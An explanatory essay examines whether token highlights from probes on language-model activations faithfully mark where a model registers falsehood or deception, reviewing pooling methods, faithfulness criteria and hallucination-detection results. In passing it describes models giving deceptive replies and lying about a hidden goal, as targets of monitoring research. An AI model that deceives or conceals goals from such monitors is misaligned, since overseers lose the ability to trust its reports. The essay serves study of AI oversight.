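# Are token highlights from internal probes faithful explanations or merely plausible ones?

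## What probe highlights are and what they could be faithful to

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal state to predict some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is false or a reply is deceptive. The model has a separate internal state for each word or word fragment, so a probe can score each one, and software can display those scores as colours over the text. A reviewer might see one word in deep red and the rest of the sentence in pale colours. The red word may mark where a falsehood registered in the model's internal state, or it may only be the word that a sensible reader would have coloured anyway. Telling these apart requires knowing exactly what the colours represent.

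People who oversee AI systems have practical reasons for wanting such highlights. Probes need little extra computation, because they read internal states that the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public version of Gemini, where they are used to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. Such a probe gives one verdict on a whole text. If the text runs to thousands of words, the reviewer still has to find the concerning passage, and a highlight could point to it. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) compares monitors given a deception probe's token-level output with monitors that are not, and rates the probe by the difference in performance. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours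 in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) presents an interface where a user can paste a conversation and see a score on every token.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add something to it (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, each activation has 8,192 numbers, so even a short sentence produces a very large table of numbers. Probe builders usually use only one layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

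Two kinds of component in each layer add to the tokens' vectors. A feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens. At any position, it reads the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. It never reads later ones, and this restriction matters a good deal for highlights.

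A linear probe takes an activation h and computes

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. The constant b shifts this sum up or down. The vector w is called the probe direction because the score rises as the activation moves along it. The score s can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 becomes 0.5.

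Researchers find w from labelled examples without changing the language model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) stress in their definition that a probe reads out information already in the activations. Bajwa and Poesio compare two common ways to find w. Logistic regression searches for the boundary that best separates, for instance, deceptive from honest examples, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. The other method, which needs no search, subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the difference as w.

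In the example below, each word and the comma in the sentence "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London" counts as one token. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Token | Invented score s | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Located | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| on | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| the | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Seine | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| River | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| , | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| the | −1.5 | 0.18 |
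| capital | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| of | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| France | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| London | 6.0 | 0.998 |

A highlight drawn from these numbers would be strong on "London", faint on "is" and absent nearly everywhere else.

The zero point of the colour scale is partly a convention. Bajwa and Poesio note that scores from logistic regression centre on zero, but raw scores from the difference of averages do not, so an entire honest paragraph could look reddish under the second method unless someone first chose a baseline. Bajwa and Poesio also colour only the tokens the probe was meant to read, which for deception are those in the assistant's reply. In one of their training pairs, these are 7 of the 56 tokens.

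### From token scores to a verdict

Most probes learn from labels on whole texts. The training data record that a reply was deceptive, without any indication of which word made it so, although it is also possible to train a probe on labels for single tokens. A probe with whole-text labels needs a pooling rule that turns many tokens into one verdict v. McKenzie and colleagues give formulas for the usual rules, and apply the sigmoid only once, after the pooling. With N tokens and a bias included in each score, the rules come to this:

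| Pooling rule | Verdict before the sigmoid | Invented example | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Maximum | v = the largest of s₁, …, s_N | 6.0 | 0.998 |
| Last token | v = s_N | 6.0 | 0.998 |
| Attention | v = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_N s_N | 0.96 | 0.72 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the mean-pooled probe passes the sentence about London and the other three flag it, on identical token scores.

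For mean pooling the link between highlight and verdict is exact. A mean-pooled probe may average the activations first and score the average, or score each token and average the scores. The results agree, because a linear function of an average equals the average of the linear function:

w·[(h₁ + … + h_N)/N] + b = [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·h_N + b)]/N

So each token contributes exactly s/N. "London" adds 6.0/12, or 0.5, and the other eleven tokens together subtract 1.0. This breakdown fails if the software applies the sigmoid to each token's score before averaging. The right-hand column of the first table averages 0.33, while the actual verdict is 0.38. The difference is small here, but it means that colours showing probabilities don't add up to the verdict.

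A finished probe gives each token a definite score, but training on whole texts constrains only the average of those scores, so the individual scores need not be right. A probe that gave −0.5 to all twelve tokens would reach the same verdict as the invented probe and receive the same penalty or reward in training, but its highlight would mark every token equally.

Under maximum pooling, the highest-scoring token alone determines the verdict. Here that token is "London", with a score of 6.0, and changing the other scores would not affect the verdict as long as none rose above 6.0. The fainter colours mark lower-scoring tokens, which did not affect the verdict. If "London" were removed, "is" would determine it with a score of 0.5. Some methods fall between maximum pooling and averaging. McKenzie and colleagues also tried averaging scores over a sliding window of 40 tokens and taking the highest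 average, so that a passage determines the verdict. Kramár and colleagues use several learned scores, take the maximum of each and add them, which lets a handful of tokens determine the verdict. They did this to improve accuracy on long inputs, where averaging dilutes a short harmful passage.

A last-token probe uses only the score at the final token. Attention runs one way, so, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, only the final position has access to the entire input. Colouring the other tokens with such a probe means applying it at positions it was not designed for. In the example, the last token happens to be the wrong word, "London". If a full stop followed it, the verdict would come from the full stop, and an accurate highlight would mark that full stop and look broken.

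Attention pooling belongs to the probe and is separate from the attention inside the language model, although the mathematics is similar. The probe learns a second vector q, the query, and gives each token a weight

aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / [exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·h_N)]

The weights are positive and sum to one. A highlight can now show either a token's weight or its score, and the two may differ. Suppose that "France" gets a weight of 0.6, "London" 0.2 and the remaining ten tokens 0.02 each, with the same invented scores as before. The verdict is then 0.6 × 0.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 − 0.02 × 12 = 0.96. Highlighting by weight would make "France" brightest, although its weight times its score is zero. Its weight still affects the verdict, because it leaves less weight for the other tokens. Highlighting by score, or by weight times score, would make "London" brightest.

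In real probes, too, a token's score and its attention weight can differ. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe to detect high-stakes requests, and they plot both numbers for two prompts. In one, "money" and "launder" have high scores and high weights, and the probe flags the prompt. In the other, "jammer" has a high score but most of the weight is on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classifies the prompt as low-stakes. Bajwa and Poesio show the weights of a probe for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. In their example, 0.38 of the total weight is on the word that repeats the user's answer. Scores and weights can both be shown as a heat-map over text, and a reviewer who does not know which is shown cannot interpret it. Researchers have also disputed whether attention weights explain anything.

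Engineers choose among these rules for accuracy, so what a highlight means often depends on a choice made without considering highlights. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging and attention did best and that last-token probes did consistently poorly. Bajwa and Poesio found last-token probes best for sycophancy, but in their data the honest and sycophantic replies usually differ in the final content word.

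### What one activation carries

A probe's score at "London" depends on the preceding text as well as the word itself. The activation there has been through many layers of attention, so it contains traces of "capital", "France" and whatever came before the sentence. This is why a probe can treat "London" as false after "the capital of France is" and as unremarkable after "the capital of England is". Sarfati and colleagues remark that a single activation holds context from the preceding tokens in compressed and filtered form.

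*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much information from other tokens is mixed into each token's vector in BERT. A token's own contribution shrank with every layer, though it usually remained the largest single one, and most of the added context came from nearby words. The paper warned against probing a vector for facts about its word without considering how much of the word is still in it. That warning also applies to today's models, although the figures do not carry over because attention in BERT runs in both directions and theirs runs in only one.

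In a direct demonstration with a deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio gave Llama-3.1-8B the same true statement twice, once after an instruction describing an honest assistant and once after one describing a deceptive assistant. They coloured only the statement. Because its words are identical both times, any difference in colour comes from the instruction. A harder test used 54 examples from invented scenarios. In one scenario, a sales assistant assures an allergic customer that a T-shirt contains no cotton, using the same words whether or not this is true. Four of five probes separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

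So information from the context reaches the scored tokens and is strong enough to determine a verdict, but the result doesn't establish what that information is. In the first experiment, the instruction contains the word "deceptive", and a trace of that word carried forward to each later token would highlight the statement just as well as any judgement about lying.

The one-way rule limits what a highlight can reflect. Replacing "London" with "Paris" leaves the activations and scores of the eleven earlier tokens exactly the same, because none of them can draw on what comes later. If "Paris" scored −2.0, the mean-pooled verdict would drop from −0.5 to about −1.17, entirely because of the final token. The pale red on "is" therefore can't be a response to the falsehood that follows, unless the model was about to write that falsehood itself. Any token after "London" may carry a trace of the error,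 so colour may spread to words that are not themselves wrong.

Some researchers trace a probe's prediction back through the model to the input tokens that influenced it, instead of reading off a score at each position. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for probes that recognise relations between entities, such as a bridge crossing a river. The tokens with high attribution matched only weakly with the words most typical of the relation. This result can't be extended to falsehood probes, but which token scored high is a separate question from which word was responsible.

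### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

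Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat-map that colours random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking colours, and their decisions improve, even though the colours reflect nothing about how the model reached any answer. A highlight can therefore be useful without being faithful, so a finding that reviewers do better with highlights would not establish faithfulness.

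The London sentence has the same problem. Someone with an atlas and no access to the model would also colour "London", so the highlight is highly plausible but weak evidence about the model. Colour on the full stop would accurately show where a last-token verdict came from, but hardly anyone would find it convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that faithfulness should not be measured by human judgement or against words that people have marked as the right answer, since both bring in expectations about what the model ought to have done. They treat a heat-map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which can be tested, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the decision changes. They also want faithfulness measured by degree. Every explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and calling an explanation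 unfaithful on those grounds is uninformative. No standard measure has emerged since. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on stand-in tests with differing assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

### Faithful to the verdict, to the representation or to the behaviour

Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind a single system whose prediction needs explaining. A probe highlight involves two systems, the probe with its verdict and the language model with its text, so calling a highlight "faithful" is vague unless we specify what it is supposed to reflect.

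A highlight could be faithful to the probe's verdict. For a mean-pooled linear probe, this follows from arithmetic, because the contributions from each position add up to the probe's score. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to check, and here the sum is exact only over positions, not over words. Deleting "France" from the sentence removes its contribution but also changes the activation at "London". A highlight can also reflect the verdict well when the verdict is wrong. McKenzie and colleagues found that their high-stakes probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it once they removed "emergency". Highlighting that word would have explained the probe's mistake well.

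A reviewer usually also wants a highlight to reflect the model's own representation of falsity, meaning whatever in the activations varies with whether the model treats a statement as false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. If a model had somehow learned that London is the capital of France, it would write the example sentence without any knowing falsehood. A red "London" would then correctly mark a factual error but misrepresent what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained two models so that the same denial of a hidden goal was a lie from one and honest from the other. A probe distinguished the denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe was a small transformer rather than a linear probe, and it scored whole replies, so the result concerns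 what activations contain, not where a highlight falls.

A score that reliably tracks falsity may be tracking only something correlated with it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a stricter standard from the philosophical literature, on which an internal feature represents something only if it causally affects how the model deals with that thing and the model uses it to succeed at its task. Their example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified the feature, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature was more than a correlate.

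Highlights could also be faithful to the model's behaviour, so that the red word shows a reviewer what made the model lie. This is the hardest target, partly because of timing. A model chooses each token from the activation at the previous position, so if the model wrote "London" itself, it chose the word using the activation at "is". The activation at "London" exists only once the word is there, so it cannot have caused that word. It can influence what the model writes next, such as a correction or a second lie that supports the first.

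Influence on later text is also uncertain. Bajwa and Poesio added their deception directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a technique called steering. On a set of role-play scenarios, their strongest push along the difference-of-averages direction shifted the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a transcript was deceptive by about a third of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The same push did not make the model's own replies more deceptive. Another model graded their deceptiveness from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.7 both with and without the push. Weaker pushes raised the average to 7.3 at most. Each average covers only 24 replies, and nobody compared the grader with human raters. Still, a highlight drawn from that direction might be faithful to how the model classifies a text but explain little about why the model wrote one.

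## The view that highlights show where a model registers a falsehood

On the most favourable view of highlights, the red on "London" marks where the model registered that something was wrong, not just a word that a reader could identify as false. This view holds only if activations differ between false and true words, a probe detects the difference at the right token, and the difference arises because the model treats the words as false. Researchers have strong evidence for the first condition, partial evidence for the second, and little so far for the third.

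### The argument from direct access

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that monitoring outputs alone is insufficient because a model might write harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning is misaligned. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the deception team at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that methods that read a model's internal representations can use information already encoded in the model, so the monitor doesn't need to become ever more powerful. For example, to catch an invented court case, a text monitor needs stored or retrieved information about which cases exist. If the model's activations already distinguish invented cases from remembered ones, a probe with a few thousand weights can detect the invention without that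 information.

Bajwa and Poesio coloured the same true statement under two different instructions. Their experiment fits this argument because someone who saw only the statement would have had no basis for colouring the two copies differently.

If activations hold more information than the text reveals, a probe should also detect falsehoods better than the model does when asked. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this on two Llama models in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They quoted a sentence from a model's reply back to it and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination, meaning plausible-sounding but incorrect content. The models' judgements reached AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.89 on short trivia answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long replies, well below the probes' scores on the same sentences. Fine-tuning the models to answer this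 question barely helped, which suggests that the probes' advantage did not come merely from having seen labelled examples.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, found a similar gap in Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. They sampled up to 256 attempts by the model to correct each of its errors, then selected one using either probes or the model's own grades from 1 to 10. With 256 attempts, the probes' selections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Unlike the model, the probes were trained on graded examples, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with fine-tuning.

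Direct access to a model's internal state does not always bring an advantage. GPT-4o did about as well as the Apollo researchers' probe when they gave it the transcripts and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. Access alone also does little to establish what a highlight means. A probe that had learned to give "London" a high score would also read the model's internal state, but it would colour the word just as red after "the capital of England is", where London is the correct answer.

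### Labels for single tokens

In April 2025, a researcher published a short experiment that aimed to make highlights sharper. Existing deception probes often gave scores that fluctuated from word to word, or highlighted nearly everything, so a monitor could not use them to choose a passage to ask about. Training on whole texts does little to constrain the scores of individual tokens, so the researcher labelled each token individually.

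Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The sentence about London is one of the incorrect answers, and its correct version ends in "Paris". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model, then marked the tokens that made an answer false. It processed about 150 incorrect answers, but left out tokens in around 10% of them and marked nothing as false in around 30%. The researcher discarded those answers, which left about 100 with usable labels. Every token in a correct answer automatically got the label 0.

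The model under study was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model with about half a billion parameters. The researcher ran the answers through it, took the activations after layer 12 and trained logistic regression probes in four ways:

| What the probe learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| The mean activation of each answer | Separated true from false answers, but with diluted and unreliable colours |
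| The last token of each answer | Similar accuracy on whole answers, also diluted |
| Every token, each with its answer's label | Poor accuracy |
| Every token, each with its own label | Coloured mostly the wrong words and little else |

Giving every token its answer's label was bound to work badly, because the words before an error usually score the same in both answers.

On held-out answers, the probe with individual token labels usually coloured only the false word, although it failed on examples involving Warsaw and Sofia. Even the mean probe's brightest highlight did not show where the error was, because the highest score fell on the same token in both the correct and the incorrect answer. The mean probe could still tell the two answers apart.

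The token-level probe also classified whole answers better than the mean probe. It was trained on only 114 answers, compared with more than 600 for the mean probe, but every token in them was labeled. The two probes had different test sets, so chance may have contributed to the result.

This experiment tested falsehood probes themselves and shows that sharp highlights are possible, but the evidence is thin. The published highlights are a handful of lightly selected examples from one narrow format. The researcher also used the held-out answers to choose the strength of regularisation, a setting that discourages large probe weights, although the scores varied little with it. The probe worked only partly on factual statements that were not answers to questions, and it tended to wrongly highlight numbers and multi-token names. A direction that captured the model's general representation of falsity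 should depend less on format, but about 100 training answers may be too few to find one.

The write-up proposes moving every label by one token and training again, a check that the researcher did not run. If a probe learned the shifted labels just as easily, the sharpness would mostly reflect how trainable probes are. If the shifted labels were harder to learn, that would suggest that the activations make "this word is false" unusually easy to read. Claude wrote all the answers, so the probe could at best show how Qwen registers someone else's false statement, and could not detect an intention to lie.

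### From single sentences to long replies

Obeso and colleagues applied token-level training to models with up to 70 billion parameters and replies of many paragraphs, to detect hallucinated entities such as invented people, dates and citations. Entities have clear boundaries in the text, and a probe can score them as they appear, whereas a claim often becomes clear only at the end of a sentence. Checking a claim also usually means rewriting it in a form that no longer lines up with the original tokens.

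Obeso and colleagues began with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual detail, and added about ten times as many covering specialised topics, biographies, research citations and court cases. Each model wrote replies to these prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated. They discarded any entity that did not match the original text word for word, because the labelling model could itself invent things.

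The probe is linear and gives each token a score p between 0 and 1. It reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Training minimises this quantity:

L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ cᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest p in s)

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty equal to −ln p when the correct label y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. The first sum covers every token i, with label 1 for tokens in hallucinated entities and 0 for all others. The weight cᵢ is 10 inside any labelled entity and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary words greatly outnumber entities and would otherwise dominate training. The second sum covers each span s, the run of tokens that makes up a labelled entity, and uses only its highest-scoring token. The setting ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the span penalty replaces the token penalty.

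Obeso and colleagues illustrate the need for both parts with "born in 2002", where the label may cover the whole phrase although only the final "02" is wrong. Suppose the phrase has four tokens, which score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their penalties are 2.30, 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, which total about 63 after multiplying by 10, so the first sum pushes the probe to highlight the whole phrase. The second sum counts only the last token and adds 0.11.

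Scoring all four tokens at 0.9 would also add 0.11, so the span penalty alone does not require a sharp highlight on a false phrase. True phrases push the probe towards one, because if "born in 1950" is correct, all its tokens must score low, including "born" and "in". To avoid penalties on true phrases, the probe can therefore give high scores only to tokens whose activations differ between true and false cases.

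This supports the view. The labels give the rough location of an error, but the activations determine where within it the brightest colour falls. The method offers less assurance outside the labelled entities, because once ω reaches 1, the first sum disappears and nothing penalises colour on the surrounding words. Display choices can also hide some of that colour. In an example from a legal text, Obeso and colleagues leave out scores below 0.4.

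They also trained probes with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights inside the model's layers that train together with the probe. The adapters make detection more accurate by changing the model that the probe reads. With the default settings, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 70.9% to 67.4%, and a judge model preferred its replies to the original's only 34% of the time. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's output removed this damage and kept nearly all the gain in detection. Even so, a highlight from a LoRA probe describes the adapted model, so the linear probe gives cleaner evidence about what the original model registers.

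The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model was about the next token. Semantic entropy measures how spread out ten sampled continuations are when grouped by meaning. Recall is the share of hallucinated cases that the probe catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| Test set | Token entropy, AUROC | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | Linear probe, recall | LoRA probe, recall |
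|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long replies) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench (medical) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% | 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 69% | 65% |

The probes were trained only on labelled entities, but they also separated right from wrong solutions in MATH, so the signal extends beyond the task they were trained on. HealthBench is a weaker test of this because the training prompts included other medical questions, though not HealthBench's own. The probes did better than both measures of the model's uncertainty on all four test sets. But an AUROC near 0.9 leaves many errors for a reviewer. In the data that Prasad and colleagues collected from Gemma, the average reply had about 65 entities, 42 of them supported. If the linear probe performed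 as it did on LongFact, it would flag about 15 of the other 23, miss 8 and wrongly flag 4 supported ones.

These figures are weaker evidence of where a falsehood occurs than the highlights suggest. On long replies, each entity's score is the highest among its tokens, and the evaluation covers only entities that the labelling model had already marked. The median marked span has five tokens, and a probe could highlight any of them, or many ordinary words between entities, without affecting its AUROC. In the mathematics test, the score is the highest of any token in the whole solution, and the label records only whether the final answer was right. Success there shows that a probe can recognise flawed solutions, but not that it highlights the faulty step.

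The probes register the problem early enough to act on it. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping a reply as soon as any token's score passed 0.5 and replacing it with an admission of ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28% to 50%. However, it attempted only 19% of the questions, down from 76%, and so gave fewer than half as many correct answers. Each token's score depends only on the text up to that point, so at least part of the signal exists by the time the wrong word appears.

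These numbers are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. A human annotator who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also rewrote Wikipedia passages as dialogue, planted 904 errors in 100 of them and ran the labelling process, which found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Invented details in real replies are probably harder to check than facts from Wikipedia, so the true error rates may be higher. With labels this noisy, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC below 1, and a probe could raise its score by reproducing the labelling model's mistakes. When the more capable Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 of the replies, the probes' measured AUROC rose by about 0.01. This is mildly reassuring, because better labels should lower the score of a probe that mainly copies the original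 labelling model, although both labelling models belong to the same family.

### Finding the words as well as judging them

A reviewer reading a new reply has no entities marked in advance, so Prasad and colleagues built a system that also finds them. One probe, a small transformer, predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and a separate attention probe predicts whether the entity is hallucinated. On entities marked in advance, the attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.94. When the system had to find the entities itself as the model wrote, 85% of its flags were correct, but it detected only 56% of the hallucinations. This live test also used a further-trained version of Gemma, so the difficulty of finding entities may not explain the whole drop in performance.

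In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) set a stricter task: marking the exact token where a hallucination begins and then the tokens that continue it. On replies by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, their simplest probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 for the first token, similar to the entity results. But only about 32% of the tokens it marked as beginnings were correct, and it found 39% of the beginnings. Only 265 of the 10,985 test tokens were first tokens, so even a low rate of false alarms produced more false flags than correct ones. More elaborate classifiers were right more often but found fewer beginnings. Results were worse on Mistral-7B, where first tokens made up less than 0.5% of the text. All these figures come from single training runs.

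Continuations looked easier to detect in one model, TinyLlama, where the probe's F1 score was 0.80. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets found, and a perfect score is 1. However, flagging every token would have scored about 0.73, because 57% of the tokens in that test set were continuations. On SmolLM2, where continuations were less common, the probe's F1 score was only 0.49.

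*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) also notes that probes on activations score lower when they must locate each hallucinated token than when they judge a whole response. It cites a 2025 finding by Snel and Oh that the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, is informative at the first token of a hallucinated span, with an AUROC near 0.8, but nearly useless at the tokens after it. Probe scores may not behave the same way, but the finding is a reason to expect that when a highlight colours a whole invented name evenly, the evenness comes partly from the probe's training labels.

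Better probes might close the gap. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, worked with Obeso and colleagues' data but replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and added a penalty that discourages high scores on more than a few tokens. They report an AUROC of 0.953 on LongFact, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe on the same model. These results call for caution because the accuracy column repeats the AUROC column exactly, the entropy baseline is near chance on LongFact and far below it on TriviaQA, and the linear probe did better on the medical test. By contrast, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that plain logistic regression matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs in three models of about 7 billion parameters, tested on matched pairs of examples. Most of the signal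 lay along the direction between the average activations of the two classes, and detection fell to chance when they removed it. If this holds outside matched pairs, replacing a linear probe with a more complex one would improve highlights little.

Precise highlights do not require access to the activations of the model that wrote the text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned other models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to mark errors in GPT-4o-mini's mathematical solutions from the text alone. These models had token-level F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.69 against labels from much stronger models. Probes on one model can also detect errors in another model's text, so a well-placed highlight does not by itself show what the writing model registered.

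### Falsity in the world and falsity for the model

The labels in these experiments mark what is false in the world, as determined by a web search or another model, while the favourable view is about what the model treats as false. Some of the 28% to 35% of hallucinated entities that the LongFact probes missed may be errors that the model had learned as facts. Obeso and colleagues did not sort the misses by whether the model treated them as false, so the number is unknown.

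The successes are ambiguous for a related reason. When a model invents a citation, its activations may reflect that the citation is false, or only that the model has no memory of any such work. A probe could separate invented citations from real ones in either case, and it would highlight the same words. But a reviewer should draw different conclusions in the two cases, because a model that is guessing is not lying. The detection results therefore support the claim that activations at false entities differ from those at true ones, and that a simple probe can detect the difference as the text is generated. They do not establish whether the difference represents falsity or whether the model uses it.

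*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* reports that Apollo's deception probe sometimes fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. The highlighted words in such a confession are about deception, so the highlighting looks well placed, but the model is telling the truth when it writes them.

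## The view that highlights only look right

A sceptic would not be surprised that a deception probe highlights honest confessions. Training rewards a probe for scoring high wherever the labels mark a falsehood or a deceptive reply, and the probe can use anything in the activations that predicts those labels. Activations contain much more than the model's own judgement, such as the current word and the topic and style of the passage. If annotators mostly mark exact dates and obscure names, a probe can learn to highlight those. On similar text, it would then highlight roughly the words an annotator would, even if the model had not registered any of them as false.

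The sceptic argues that highlights could look just as good if the model had no representation of falsity, so their looking good is no evidence that it has one. The sceptic can still accept that models represent falsity.

Highlights can look accurate even if the probe can't tell true answers from false ones. Take the false twelve-token sentence that ends in "London" and its true counterpart that ends in "Paris". Suppose a probe has learned only to find where the answer goes, so it gives "London" and "Paris" the same high score and every other token a low one. Of the 24 tokens, only "London" has the label 1. Its score beats 22 of the other 23 and ties with "Paris", so the AUROC over tokens is 22.5/23, or about 0.98. The highlight is perfect on the false sentence, and the defect appears only on the true one, where "Paris" is highlighted just as strongly.

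The probe trained on individual token labels in the April 2025 experiment mostly passes this check, because the published examples show each answer beside its true counterpart, and the true answers are nearly uncoloured. Obeso and colleagues avoid the problem in their evaluation by comparing hallucinated entities only with supported ones. A single accuracy figure over all tokens, however, can hide the problem.

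### What the text alone gives away

If a classifier that sees only the text can predict the labels, a probe may be using the same cues. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares probes with ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For a model with 4 billion parameters, these features predicted whether a written conclusion was correct with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97, while the probes reached 0.82 to 0.84. Adding the probes to the features did not improve the predictions. The features worked well because the model usually failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone could see.

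*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods of detecting hallucinations. On HaluEval, a popular benchmark, a measure of word similarity between the correct and hallucinated answers reached 0.98 without any access to a model. The paper attributes this to the benchmark's construction, which puts both answers in the prompt. On two other datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, where models had written freely, the same measure did no better than chance. Probes still reached 0.91 on HaluBench, so they were detecting something that word similarity does not capture, though other textual cues could explain the result. On RAGTruth, no method did better than chance.

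All of these results concern whole answers. To test highlights in the same way, one could train a text-only classifier on the same token labels and use it to highlight the same passages. Wherever its highlights matched the probe's, using the activations would have made no difference to what the reviewer saw.

### Errors in other models' text

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models, using that model's own replies, and then tested each probe by having its model read the other models' replies. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for the model's own text. They conclude that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that don't depend on the model. In a related test, a probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's replies as when trained on Mistral's own.

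This result rules out the version of the favourable view in which the probe detects doubt or intent that the writing model had when it chose the words, because the reading model did not choose them. The probe may instead be detecting a cue in the text. Invented passages may share recognisable features, such as implausibly neat citations, which a probe could learn from one model's replies and recognise in another's.

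But the reading model may also have learned the relevant facts. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France can spot a mistake about it in someone else's essay, and Llama may detect errors in Gemma's reply in the same way. A highlight would then reflect a real representation of falsity in Llama, rather than in the model that wrote the reply.

Two further patterns fit this second explanation somewhat better. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and every probe did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that small models lack the knowledge to check what larger ones write. This evidence is not decisive. Obeso and colleagues point out that larger models also have more adapter weights to train. Adapters give a probe more capacity to learn text cues than a plain linear probe has. Smaller models may also make cruder errors that are easier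 to recognise by style.

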